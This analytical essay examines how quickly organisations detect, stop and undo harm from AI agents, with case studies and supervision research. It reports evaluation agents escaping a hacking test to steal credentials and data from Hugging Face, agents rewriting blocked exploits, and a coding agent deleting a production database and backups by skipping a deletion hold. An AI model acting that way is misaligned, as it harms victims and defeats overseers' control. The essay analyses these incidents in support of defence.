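Hugging Face was quick by ordinary standards. Its time of 2 days 10 hours is about a sixth of Mandiant's median dwell time, even though it includes the time taken to decide and to cut the agents off. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's estimate of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", which agrees with OpenAI's timestamps.

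Cutting off the network ended the intrusion but came too late to prevent the theft. By 17:28 on July 12, agents had copied a 731-megabyte private file of test material into OpenAI's research environment. Early on July 13, they copied some of Hugging Face's source code. The last recovered action came almost 21 hours after the first copy and more than 13 hours after the second.

Losing access to Hugging Face did not stop the agents, which went on running at OpenAI. The alert of July 19 came nearly six days after their last recovered action in the Hugging Face campaign. A victim can contain an attack on its own machines, but only OpenAI could switch these agents off, and it did not know that it should.

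#### Why the victim understood first

Hugging Face discovered the theft at least six days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had committed it. OpenAI had richer evidence, since the message board was on its own server and it could read the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the campaign from scattered logs and records recovered from the agents' outside base, using AI to help read them.

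Hugging Face had a reason to treat the activity as harmful that OpenAI lacked. An unknown party running commands on a company's live systems is an intruder. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert that staff could trace to ExploitGym on June 27 probably looked like a normal result of the test. That would explain why correctly identifying the source made the alert less alarming, but it is a guess about what the on-call staff thought, since OpenAI gives no reason for their advice.

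OpenAI's case may not be a failure to notice. People saw a signal on June 27 and worked out which agents were responsible and roughly what they were doing. Arguably, the noticing premise held two weeks before the attack, and the failure came at the next step, when staff decided to let the run continue.

This reading is partly right, and it is the more favorable one to OpenAI's alarms. But the detection lag ends when someone responsible knows that something is wrong, and the leaders who handled the July 5 repairs did not know about the board. On either reading, nobody at OpenAI knew of the theft from Hugging Face for about nine days. By then the agents had finished it and begun attacking OpenAI, so the alerts did not protect Hugging Face.

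OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring, in which programs read the models' step-by-step reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often explicit, but OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for. A page would only have put a signal in front of a person, as happened on June 27.

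The evidence about the early signals comes only from OpenAI. Redwood Research and METR, another research group that evaluates AI models, investigated independently, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation at July 7 to 13. They could therefore check what the agents did during the attack. They did not examine the sighting in late May, the advice of June 27 or the repairs of July 5, the events that matter most for judging how soon OpenAI could have noticed.

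### Disclosure dates

Other AI companies had test breaches in 2026, and the public dates make their detection look slower. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that went back to April. In September, Google confirmed a breach that had happened during a test in May. These gaps of about three and four months end when the breaches were publicly disclosed or confirmed, so the companies may have noticed sooner.

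The April and May disclosure dates are consistent with both quick and very slow detection. A disclosure date is the day a company chose to tell the public, so it gives only the latest day on which the company could have found out. A firm that discovers a breach within an hour and spends three months investigating, warning the victims and consulting lawyers would disclose it at about the same time as a firm that discovers it after three months and announces it the next morning.

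OpenAI's case shows how far apart the two dates can be. The company made its disclosure on July 21, one day after it linked the theft to its agents, but 24 days after staff traced the June 27 alert to the evaluation and eight weeks after an internal team saw the message board. Hugging Face published three days after the agents' last recovered action.

Early accounts can also misdate the first sighting. On July 29, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cited a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape on the weekend of July 18 and 19, and noted that the exact date of OpenAI's realisation was still unknown. OpenAI's later technical report moved the first sighting of forbidden internet access back to late May. This did not change how long OpenAI took to understand the attack, but it showed that the company had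 the relevant signals before the attack began. Anyone who had calculated a detection lag from the July coverage would have blamed missing alarms, but staff had seen the alarms and misjudged them.

### A campaign of days as a test of brief action

The Hugging Face campaign is at the long end of what counts as a brief action. Many of the agents worked in short-lived sandboxes, but they left tools and stolen credentials on the message board for others to use, so the campaign lasted four and a half days. This gave the defenders far more time than a burst of a few minutes would have.

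The number of actions also gave defenders more to detect. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and failed actions leave traces too. Hugging Face found the intrusion by correlating signals, which works better with more signals. An attacker that made only twenty requests, all successful, would have left the same system very little to correlate.

Suppose the agents had stopped at 05:04 on July 11, when the stolen credentials reached the message board. The theft would have taken 26 minutes on a Saturday morning, and Hugging Face would have had only an odd dataset and a few unusual requests in its logs. In reality the agents made thousands more attempts that day, and Hugging Face still did not shut them out until Monday. It seems very unlikely that it would have noticed the shorter theft sooner, and it might not have noticed until somebody used the credentials.

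The damage in this case was small, but that doesn't show how much fast detection helps. Schneier's extract from the company's summary lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents reached, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents had administrator access by early Sunday, about a day before Hugging Face probably detected them. An attacker could have deleted everything then. Hugging Face would have noticed at once because its site would have gone down, but by then it would have needed backups more than a faster alarm.

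## How long it takes to decide and stop it

On Monday, September 21, 2026, an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit, staffed mostly by volunteer researchers, that looks for security flaws and warns the people who can fix them. The agent used two flaws in the helpdesk program Zammad that its maker did not yet know about. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit*, the agent gained full control of the server in seconds, then reached other services and copied data. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy", and at one point the agent's bulk password guessing spoiled its own attempt to intercept traffic.

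According to one published account, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to first respond and 9 more hours to contain it, about 28 hours in all. Other reports disagree, including Infosecurity Magazine, which reported that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on September 24. That date is almost certainly wrong, because DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, dates its case file to September 22. The magazine may have taken its date from the team's first post, published on September 24.

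The 19-hour figure fits the case file. A first response 19 hours and 19 minutes after the attack began would have fallen on Tuesday the 22nd, unless the attack began before 4:41 on Monday morning. The figure also fits the reports that DIVD found the breach the next day, if those reports count discovery from when people began to act.

Xataka's *La IA está rompiendo todas las barreras de la ciberseguridad* is harder to reconcile with the other account because it says DIVD blocked access as soon as it noticed anything odd. Both accounts could be true if a program raised an alarm after 19 minutes and nobody read it until the next day. The detection lag would then be about 19 hours and the decision lag short. If a person did understand the alarm after 19 minutes, the 19 hours were decision lag. DIVD's case list gives only dates, so it can't show which happened. Either way, a better sensor could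 have saved at most 19 minutes out of 28 hours.

Chainstack, which runs blockchain servers for other companies, was slow to discover an intrusion but quick to stop it. An attacker using ARTEX entered a test system on October 26 and reached live systems on October 29, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). Chainstack noticed on October 31 and cut the attacker's access the same day. It reacted faster than DIVD, but the intruder still had about four times as long inside because Chainstack took five days to notice.

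### What fills the hours

Much of the time between an alarm and an order goes on working out whether the alarm is real. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, and interviewed 21. The figure in the title is a participant's estimate, not a measurement. The analysts attributed most of their false alarms to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly report an event with an innocent explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. A more accurate sensor wouldn't help with these, because somebody has to know what the organisation is doing that day. OpenAI's staff faced a similar question on June 27, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

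Security teams receive too many alerts to investigate every one. Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection*, a survey of 2,000 analysts, reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day per team, and the analysts said they could not deal with 67 per cent of them. At five minutes each, investigating them all would take 374 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of 47 people. Vectra sells detection software and has an interest in reporting a large number, but even a tenth as many alerts would take five people all day.

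Each manual lookup or handoff between analysts takes minutes, which add up to hours over a working day, according to The Hacker News, a trade site. AI tools have helped less than their buyers hoped. The Hacker News also reports that in an early 2026 survey of roughly 200 security operations centres, 71 per cent said AI had given them some value or none. The survey asked about perceived value, so it does not show whether alerts now wait less time.

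The team then has to find out how far the intruder has got. Disconnecting one server achieves little if the attacker has a password that works on ten others. Responders to human intrusions therefore often watch quietly until they have found every foothold, then close them all at once. This is riskier against an agent, which can open new footholds while they watch. But acting on partial knowledge is also risky, because the agent can work around whatever they block. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the agent changed its approach without instructions from its operator when security software blocked one of its exploits, and wrote a replacement when the software blocked a tool for moving traffic.

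The search may also lead outside the organisation. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes a compromise that affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations. Nobody at ConnectWise could disable accounts at all of them.

Many victims need outside help to stop an intruder, and the firms that provide it can run out of capacity. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms he called were at capacity. A wave of attacks thus lengthens each victim's response time, even if no single attack is faster than before.

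#### The price of stopping

Whoever decides on a shutdown has to weigh the damage from the attack against the damage from the shutdown. On December 2, 2026, Intersolve, which runs the technology behind more than 80 per cent of Dutch gift cards, discovered a hack and took its whole platform offline as a precaution. Hart van Nederland's *Cadeaukaarten niet te gebruiken door hack* reports that this disabled the cards of about 800 brands three days before the Dutch gift-giving evening of December 5. The shutdown also disabled grocery cards from the Red Cross, which says tens of thousands of households are entitled to one. Intersolve did not yet know whether the intruders had taken any personal data.

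Disconnection can last much longer than the attack. The German research institute IDOS took its email system off the network after an incident in July 2026. According to IDOS's *Technical Security Incident, July 2026* (2026), emails sent from July 27 onward did not arrive, and the institute aimed to be reachable again by August 21, almost four weeks later.

A rough calculation shows when it is cheaper to shut a system down before investigating an alarm. Suppose an hour offline costs a firm €20,000, an hour of a genuine attack costs €500,000, and an analyst needs an hour to check an alarm. If she shuts the system down while she checks, the firm loses €20,000. If she leaves it running, the expected loss is €500,000 times the chance that the alarm is genuine. Shutting down is cheaper if that chance is above 20,000 / 500,000, or 4 per cent. If one alarm in a hundred is genuine, leaving the system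 running is cheaper.

If a faster attacker does five times as much damage in the same hour, the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent, and the same one-in-a-hundred alarm justifies a shutdown. The firm would then go offline needlessly 99 times for each real attack, which few managers would put up with. The calculation also assumes that the attack is still going on. If the agent finished before the alarm, the shutdown costs €20,000 and prevents no damage.

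#### Nights and weekends

Mandiant found that over half of ransomware compromises happen outside working hours. Darktrace, which sells automated defences, cites this as a sign that attackers choose those hours deliberately, but attacks at random times would also mostly fall outside working hours, because a 40-hour working week leaves out 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76 per cent.

Defenders face this problem whatever the attackers' motives. If a company's security staff work nine to five, Monday to Friday, with nobody on call, an alarm at a random moment goes unseen for about 15 hours on average, and one just after five on a Friday goes unseen for 64. DIVD's 19-hour delay is close to what such a timetable would produce, although the institute may have had other reasons for it.

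### People who supervise fast machines

Better staffing would put someone in front of the screen at all hours, but people are bad at watching screens. During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines, and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Each subject sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face, on which a pointer moved one step every second. The subject had to press a key whenever the pointer moved two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half hour. The subjects missed about 16 per cent of these double steps in the first half hour, and more than a quarter in each of the later ones. Subjects who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not decline in this way.

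When a car that drives itself needs help, the driver must take over as well as notice. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. They were slower with a phone in their hands and faster in urgent situations, which partly explains why average times in emergency tests are short. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency.

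*Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over, so a driver may have both hands on the wheel before being in control. The delay between a first action and an effective one matters for measuring any response. For example, a security team can log its first command within a minute of an alarm and still be far from an effective one.

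Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the parts they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator is also out of practice when it fails. Bainbridge noted that some process operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone called in during an emergency cannot do.

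Her most relevant point for AI agents is that a person cannot check each decision as it happens if a computer decides faster than the person can or uses more information. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. Requiring approval for each action would slow the machine to human speed, but only as long as the person reads what they approve.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. The rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But a person who approves 93 requests in 100 is in a position rather like that of Mackworth's subjects, who had to respond to about one movement in 150.

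Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. So they may have been supervising differently, by watching the work and stepping in, rather than giving up on supervision. This probably suits programming, where mistakes tend to stay visible and the user can correct them, but it would not suit payments that can't be reversed.

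The experiments apply only partly to AI agents. Mackworth's subjects had one dull display and nothing else to do, while security analysts have too many alarms, so boredom explains less of what the analysts miss. Drivers had a steering wheel in front of them and, in a simulator, some reason to expect trouble. A responder called at night has to wake up, log in and work out what is happening, so the drivers' times are best read as a minimum. Bainbridge's argument about speed carries over best, because it depends on how fast the machine decides and not on the kind of machine.

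For scale, an agent working at CrowdStrike's estimated 1,500 commands an hour would issue the following numbers of commands while people caught up:

| Delay | Length | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver responds to a takeover request | 2.7 seconds | 1 |
| Driver's steering becomes steady | 40 seconds | 17 |
| Process operator gets a feel for the plant | 15 to 30 minutes | 375 to 750 |
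| Average wait for staff who work office hours | 15 hours | About 23,000 |
| DIVD's attack to containment, by the 28-hour account | 28 hours 19 minutes | About 42,000 |

Real agents spend much of their time waiting or making no progress, so the larger numbers are upper limits. Few organisations expect to match even the shorter delays with their own agents. In a survey by Saviynt, which sells identity-management software, only 5 per cent of 235 security chiefs were confident they could contain a compromised AI agent, ComplexDiscovery reports.

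### The slower clock of repair

Containment leaves the flaw in place, and the same attacker or another one can come back through it. The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon put the median time to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting on every affected machine at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, even as attackers were getting faster. An organisation may have protected its most important servers much earlier.

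Some flaws go unpatched for years. The agent in the telecoms company got in through a Cisco flaw that had had a fix since August 2026. Once inside, it used a flaw catalogued in 2020 and another from 2013. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026) reports that the Cisco flaw joined the US government's list of actively exploited flaws on November 10, and that federal agencies had until November 24 to install the fix. Two weeks is short compared with Verizon's median, but the agent had spent more than two weeks attacking the telecoms company and its customers.

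DIVD first had to wait for Zammad, the software's maker, to write fixes, and ten days after the attack neither flaw had one. Version 7 was not vulnerable to the first flaw, so DIVD advised users to upgrade to it or take the program offline, Help Net Security reported. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre advised users to copy their logs before upgrading, in case they later needed to check for a break-in. Saving that evidence is one of several good reasons for delay.

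A fix can do as much damage as an attack. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. The company then promised to release such updates in stages.

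In a staged rollout, an organisation tries the fix on a test copy of its systems, then on a few real machines, and waits for reports of problems before installing it on more. If the first group is one machine in a hundred, a bad fix breaks only that one in a hundred. Each pause leaves the remaining machines open to attack, and some, such as hospital equipment, can restart only at set times. A team facing an active attack can shorten the pauses, or block outside access to the vulnerable program while it tests. Blocking may take minutes and is easy to reverse, so an organisation need not be exposed for all 43 days unless it does nothing in the meantime.

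### What shortens the decision

Much of the decision lag comes from questions an organisation could have answered before the incident. Tim Burke, who runs the IT services company Quest Technology Management, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations should know beforehand who has the authority to isolate systems, restrict accounts and block connections, and should spend the first hour on those steps while working out what happened. Schwartau argued for much the same in 1999.

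Who can order a shutdown may depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. Isolating one laptop or suspending one password does little harm, so the analyst on duty can order it alone. Stopping a platform like Intersolve's affects many thousands of people, and a company may reasonably want a senior manager to decide. The company then needs a named deputy and a rule for when neither the manager nor the deputy answers, for example that the analyst decides after 15 minutes. With such a rule, the invented wholesaler's freeze would have taken effect at 02:35, five minutes after the first payments left the bank but well before the thief had emptied the accounts.

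The person who orders a stop must also be able to carry it out, which is harder when the agent belongs to someone else. Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out but had no way to switch them off. DIVD had no one to call, because in early October nobody knew whether the attack came from a criminal operation or somebody's test of an AI model.

Duty rosters directly address the 15-hour wait. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or at least five allowing for holidays. A large company can afford that, but a volunteer institute or small firm usually can't, and may do better with an on-call rota and a pager that goes off only for severe alarms. Hugging Face tightened this kind of arrangement after a weekend intrusion. Mackworth's results favour short spells for people who monitor screens.

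Driving studies provide some experimental support for rehearsal. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already done a takeover earlier in the same experiment. That practice was only minutes or hours old, and its benefit may fade. Bainbridge recommended regular practice for operators because automation deprives them of it. In an organisation, drills also reveal out-of-date phone numbers and managers who think someone else makes the decision. The Legal 500 adds that companies should have agreements with outside responders before an incident, since the responders may be busy when one happens.

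Advance authority and a full roster could have cut the 19 hours before DIVD's first response to minutes, but these measures would not have removed all of the 28 hours. According to the same account, the responders, who break into systems for a living or as a hobby, spent the other nine hours on containment.

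## What can be undone, and until when

Shutting the agent out of DIVD ended the attack, but DIVD could not take back the data the agent had already copied. To "reverse" an act can mean cancelling it before it takes effect, restoring the earlier state afterwards, or compensating for a loss that remains.

The invented wholesaler could cancel its first payments while the bank held them. After that, it could get the money back until the thief emptied the accounts. From then on, only an insurer or the wholesaler's own bank could cover the loss, and the thief would still have the money.

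Software engineers know the difference between restoring and compensating from the saga, a database technique from 1987. A saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with a step that offsets it. If a program books a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight, though the customer may still owe the airline a fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the way researchers now classify AI agents' actions back to the saga.

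Restoring is the most demanding. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for it. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the act must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A stolen payment usually fails the second requirement because another bank holds the money, and a leaked secret fails the third because an outsider has seen it.

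### Stolen money

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, formed in 2018, helps victims of fraudulent bank transfers by asking the receiving bank to freeze the money, a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team opened 3,900 cases in 2025, in which thieves tried to take $1.16 billion and banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. The rate for domestic transfers was 61 per cent, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, and subtracting the domestic totals from the overall totals gives 52 per cent for transfers abroad.

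An ordinary victim's chance of getting money back is probably well below 58 per cent. The team opened about 11 cases a day, while the FBI's complaint centre received almost 3,000 complaints a day, many of which involved no bank transfer. The average case involved about $300,000, compared with an average loss of about $21,000 across all complaints, so the team evidently deals mostly with large thefts. Money in a frozen account has also not yet been returned to the victim, although the FBI's summary of domestic cases labels the same percentage a recovery rate.

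The FBI tells victims that acting quickly is essential. Its annual report doesn't break down the success rate by how long they waited, but individual cases give some idea of how delay matters. In August 2025, home buyers sent over $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their lawyers, and the whole sum was still in the account when the FBI's request reached the bank. In March, the FBI froze an account that had received over $1.3 million from a victim in Missouri, then learned that the account's owner, also a scam victim, had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI had to open a second request there. Each onward transfer adds another bank that has to find the account and agree to freeze it.

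The March freeze also helped a city government in Oregon, which sent over $6 million to the same account in April. The receiving bank already knew about the fraud and questioned the payment, and the sending bank recalled it.

The FBI reports that criminals who take over a bank account can make 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once. Freezing one of 50 equal transfers saves 2 per cent of the money. A program can prepare 50 transfers almost as easily as one, but staff at each receiving bank have to handle a separate request to freeze the money.

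With cryptocurrency, there is no receiving bank to call, and a transfer is generally final once the network has recorded it. Only a few parties can interfere afterwards, such as the exchanges where thieves try to cash out and the companies that issue some of the tokens. Global Ledger, which sells software for tracing stolen funds, counted 255 thefts in 2025 and found that the funds moved before the theft became public in about 76 per cent of them (*Laundering Race 2025*, 2026). In the fastest case, they moved after 2 seconds. Global Ledger's *Crypto Hacks Report*, which covers the first half of that year, estimates that compliance teams have 10 to 15 minutes to react to an incident.

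These figures make the reversal window look shorter than it is. The first movement may only take the coins to another wallet the thief controls, and anyone can follow it on the public ledger. Cashing out takes longer. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), another Global Ledger study, found that thefts in the first half of 2026 became public after 17.7 hours on average. The funds first reached an exchange or a mixer (a service that pools many people's coins to hide their origin) 75.5 hours after that. A year earlier, the two intervals were 37.2 and 50.8 hours.

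Most of the defenders' extra time in 2026 came from hearing about the theft sooner. Sypalo and Syrotin suggest that earlier publicity makes thieves more cautious about cashing out, but the two intervals add up to about 93 hours in 2026 and 88 in 2025, so thieves slowed down by only about five hours.

Victims still recovered only 10.86 per cent of the stolen value in the first half of 2026, up from 4.6 per cent a year earlier. About half of the money stolen in 2025 was still unspent when Global Ledger published its annual figures, but only about 7 per cent had gone back to its owners. There were often days in which to seize the money, so the usual obstacle was probably that nobody had both the power and the willingness to do so.

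After the theft of about $290 million from the Kelp DAO project in April 2026, Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, was able to freeze some of the money. Its Security Council altered one of the network's core programs so that the council could act as if it were the thief, moved $71 million out of the thief's reach, and changed the program back. The money stayed frozen while the network's governing body decided what to do with it. If Sypalo and Syrotin counted it as returned, it makes up about half of what victims recovered in those six months.

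After the theft of about $270 million from the trading platform Drift Protocol, the company Circle declined to freeze the stolen tokens it had issued unless a court or the police ordered it to. Tether, a rival issuer, provided $127.5 million to repay users for their losses, but this recovered nothing from the thief. In three other cases, the thieves returned the rest of the money after the victims let them keep about 10 per cent.

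### Deleted and encrypted data

Data should be easier to restore than money, because a copy is as good as the original. In spring 2026, PocketOS, an American startup that makes software for rental businesses, nearly had no copy to restore. An AI programming agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The data was recovered, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, at least 12,000 times as long as the deletion.

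PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway, which held data deleted through its control panel for 48 hours in case a customer changed their mind. The agent had found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to send the deletion command through an older route that had no such hold. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, admits that deletions by that route ran immediately "with no way to undo it". In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted through the same route on April 13, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Officially, neither customer had any time in which to reverse the deletion, so PocketOS depended on a recovery that Railway had never promised.

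Backups fail if an attacker can delete them along with the original data. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups deliberately attacked the means of recovery in 2025. They targeted backup systems, the services that check users' identities, and the software that runs virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). Some groups deleted backup copies from cloud storage. They could also disable all the virtual machines at once by encrypting the storage beneath them, leaving the victim to "pay or rebuild". Kutscher advises companies to keep backups outside their main login system, on storage that nobody can alter. The FBI also recommends keeping copies offline or at another site.

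The age of a backup matters too. Half of the victims in Mandiant's investigations took 14 days or more to notice an intruder. By then, a company that keeps each daily backup for a week would have only copies made after the break-in, and restoring one could bring back the intruder's hidden access along with the files.

Even a successful recovery has substantial costs that official figures leave out. Victims reported $32 million in ransomware losses to the FBI in 2025, but that figure normally excludes lost business, staff time, files and equipment.

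Restoring computers can take days even when no attacker is involved, as it did after CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the update supplied 21 fields of data to a program that expected 20, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not connected during that time, but many that already had the update were stuck crashing and restarting.

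CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22. More than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors, the programs that run on customers' computers, were online by July 24, and about 99 per cent by July 29. Reaching 97 per cent took nearly six days from the release, more than 100 times the 78 minutes for which the faulty update was available. These percentages overstate the recovery because they include sensors on machines that never crashed.

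### Secrets, machines and people

The owner of a stolen password can often limit the damage by changing it, because the password is useful only while a system accepts it. But this does not undo what the thief has already done. OpenAI's agents shared the first credentials from Hugging Face 26 minutes after stealing them, so Hugging Face would have had to act within that time to keep them from other agents. Kutscher also describes ransomware groups that abuse badly configured certificate services to create administrator accounts that still work after passwords are changed. The owner therefore has to find and cancel every form of access the thief gained.

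A disclosure cannot be undone once an outsider has a readable copy of the information. Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, and Waghmare and Sufi do not let any backup or local arrangement improve the rating of an action that discloses information. The harm can fade, since stolen company results are worth little once the company publishes them, but a patient may want a diagnosis kept private for life.

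Waghmare and Sufi class physical changes as hard to recover from because correcting them takes a person or an outside process. A technician can replace a burnt-out motor in an afternoon if a spare is in stock. A large power transformer, which manufacturers usually build to order, can take a year or more to replace. Death and some injuries are permanent. Victims or their families may receive compensation through courts or insurers, but it does not reverse the harm.

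Losing data can also cause physical harm, which restoring the data may not undo. If a hospital loses its records on a Friday and restores them on Monday, a patient who needed treatment on Saturday may have been harmed by the delay.

### Delays built in on purpose

A deliberate delay creates a reversal window where there would otherwise be none. In share trading, a settlement period separates the agreement to trade from the exchange of shares for money. In the United States it has been one business day since May 2024, down from two. Customers in the European Union can back out of most online purchases during a 14-day cooling-off period. Deletion holds give users time to recover data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the route PocketOS's agent had used would now hold deletions for 48 hours as well. The software company Roboflow keeps deleted projects in a trash folder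 for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*.

A hold is useful only if someone notices the problem before the hold ends. If an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour hold ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before office staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. Someone would probably notice the loss of a busy database sooner, but might not notice the loss of an old archive.

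The person or program the hold is meant to restrain must also be unable to skip it. Roboflow lets users empty the trash to delete things right away. This helps a customer who wants the data gone, but an agent with the same permission could delete a project and empty the trash a second later.

A hold delays every honest transaction to catch a few bad ones. The financial cost can be small. If the wholesaler pays a supplier €1 million, a 48-hour hold at 5 per cent annual interest costs about €274. But a supplier who has to pay wages that day may not be able to wait. A hold on deletion also takes up storage space and preserves data that someone may have had a good reason to destroy, such as a customer's private records.

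Such delays do little to prevent copying. A company could hold large data transfers for approval, but few could hold every outgoing email for 48 hours, and one line of an email is enough to send out a stolen password.

### An undo function for AI agents

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to undo everything an agent changes. It takes snapshots of the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox. Outside services often have no snapshots, so a program called a proxy sits between the agent and the service and records how to offset each change. For example, before the agent deletes rows from a database, the proxy copies them. To roll back, the system applies the offsetting steps in reverse order and restores the sandbox. In tests on system and database administration, it added 1 to 3 per cent to the time the agent needed.

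Planarian rejects any request to an outside service whose effects it cannot offset. This is safer than treating every request as reversible, but it limits what the agent can do. The prototype's proxy supports only database commands, so an agent could not use it to pay an invoice or email a customer.

Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is changing the data the agent works on. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where somebody was. In one test, an agent edited a file, and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Merging the two versions instead removed only the agent's edit, but a person had to decide what to do when both edits affected the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original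 state exactly, so the undo would have passed a check that looked only for that match. The reversal window for shared data therefore shrinks as other people build on the change.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can repeat the harm. If an agent pays a bill and the system then restores it to a point before the payment, it may pay again unless the system recorded the payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem and the risk that a step taken to offset an earlier action will itself fail.

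Other designs leave more of the undoing to AI. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the offsetting steps in advance. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them if the measured damage increases. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can check such a rollback only after it has run.

Some agents also modify themselves, for example by rewriting their own instructions. The experiments in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) suggest that restoring a saved copy of the old instructions brings back the earlier behaviour, but having a program reconstruct them does not. The experiments covered only three reconstructions, all similar. Restoring the saved copy could not undo what the changed agent had already done to its users.

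*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found only 27 that offered any rollback mechanism. Rollback would be hard to add to many of the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, of which 203 can change something, and rated 115 of those 203 as irreversible. The ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, and they may overstate how easily the tools' effects can be undone. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI assistance, he agreed with 75, rated 67 tools as harder to undo and rated six as easier.

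An undo function also protects only against agents that run inside it. A thief has no reason to install Planarian, and a victim's own agent may bypass the safeguards. Abdelwahab writes that Railway had already built many such protections, but that PocketOS's agent "just skipped past them" by using the older route.

### Which harms meet the fourth premise

| Harm | When the reversal window closes | What remains possible afterwards |
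|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent bank payment | When the thief moves the money beyond the banks that can freeze it | Compensation |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | When the thief cashes out or hides the trail, often days later | A deal with the thief, or compensation |
| Deleted or encrypted data | When the last clean copy is gone | Rebuilding |
| Stolen password | When someone uses it | Cancelling it and finding what its user did |
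| Private information | When an outsider has a readable copy | Compensation |
| Damaged equipment | Never, if someone can repair or replace it | Not applicable |
| Permanent injury or death | When it happens | Compensation |

Deleted data is the easiest loss to undo, provided that the owner keeps clean copies where the attacker cannot reach them. The owner may still lose more than a day's work, as in the PocketOS case. Bank payments are partly recoverable, since banks froze a little over half of the money in the cases that the FBI's team pursued. Cryptocurrency transfers mostly cannot be undone at present because no one is both able and willing to act, though new rules or stronger emergency powers could change that.

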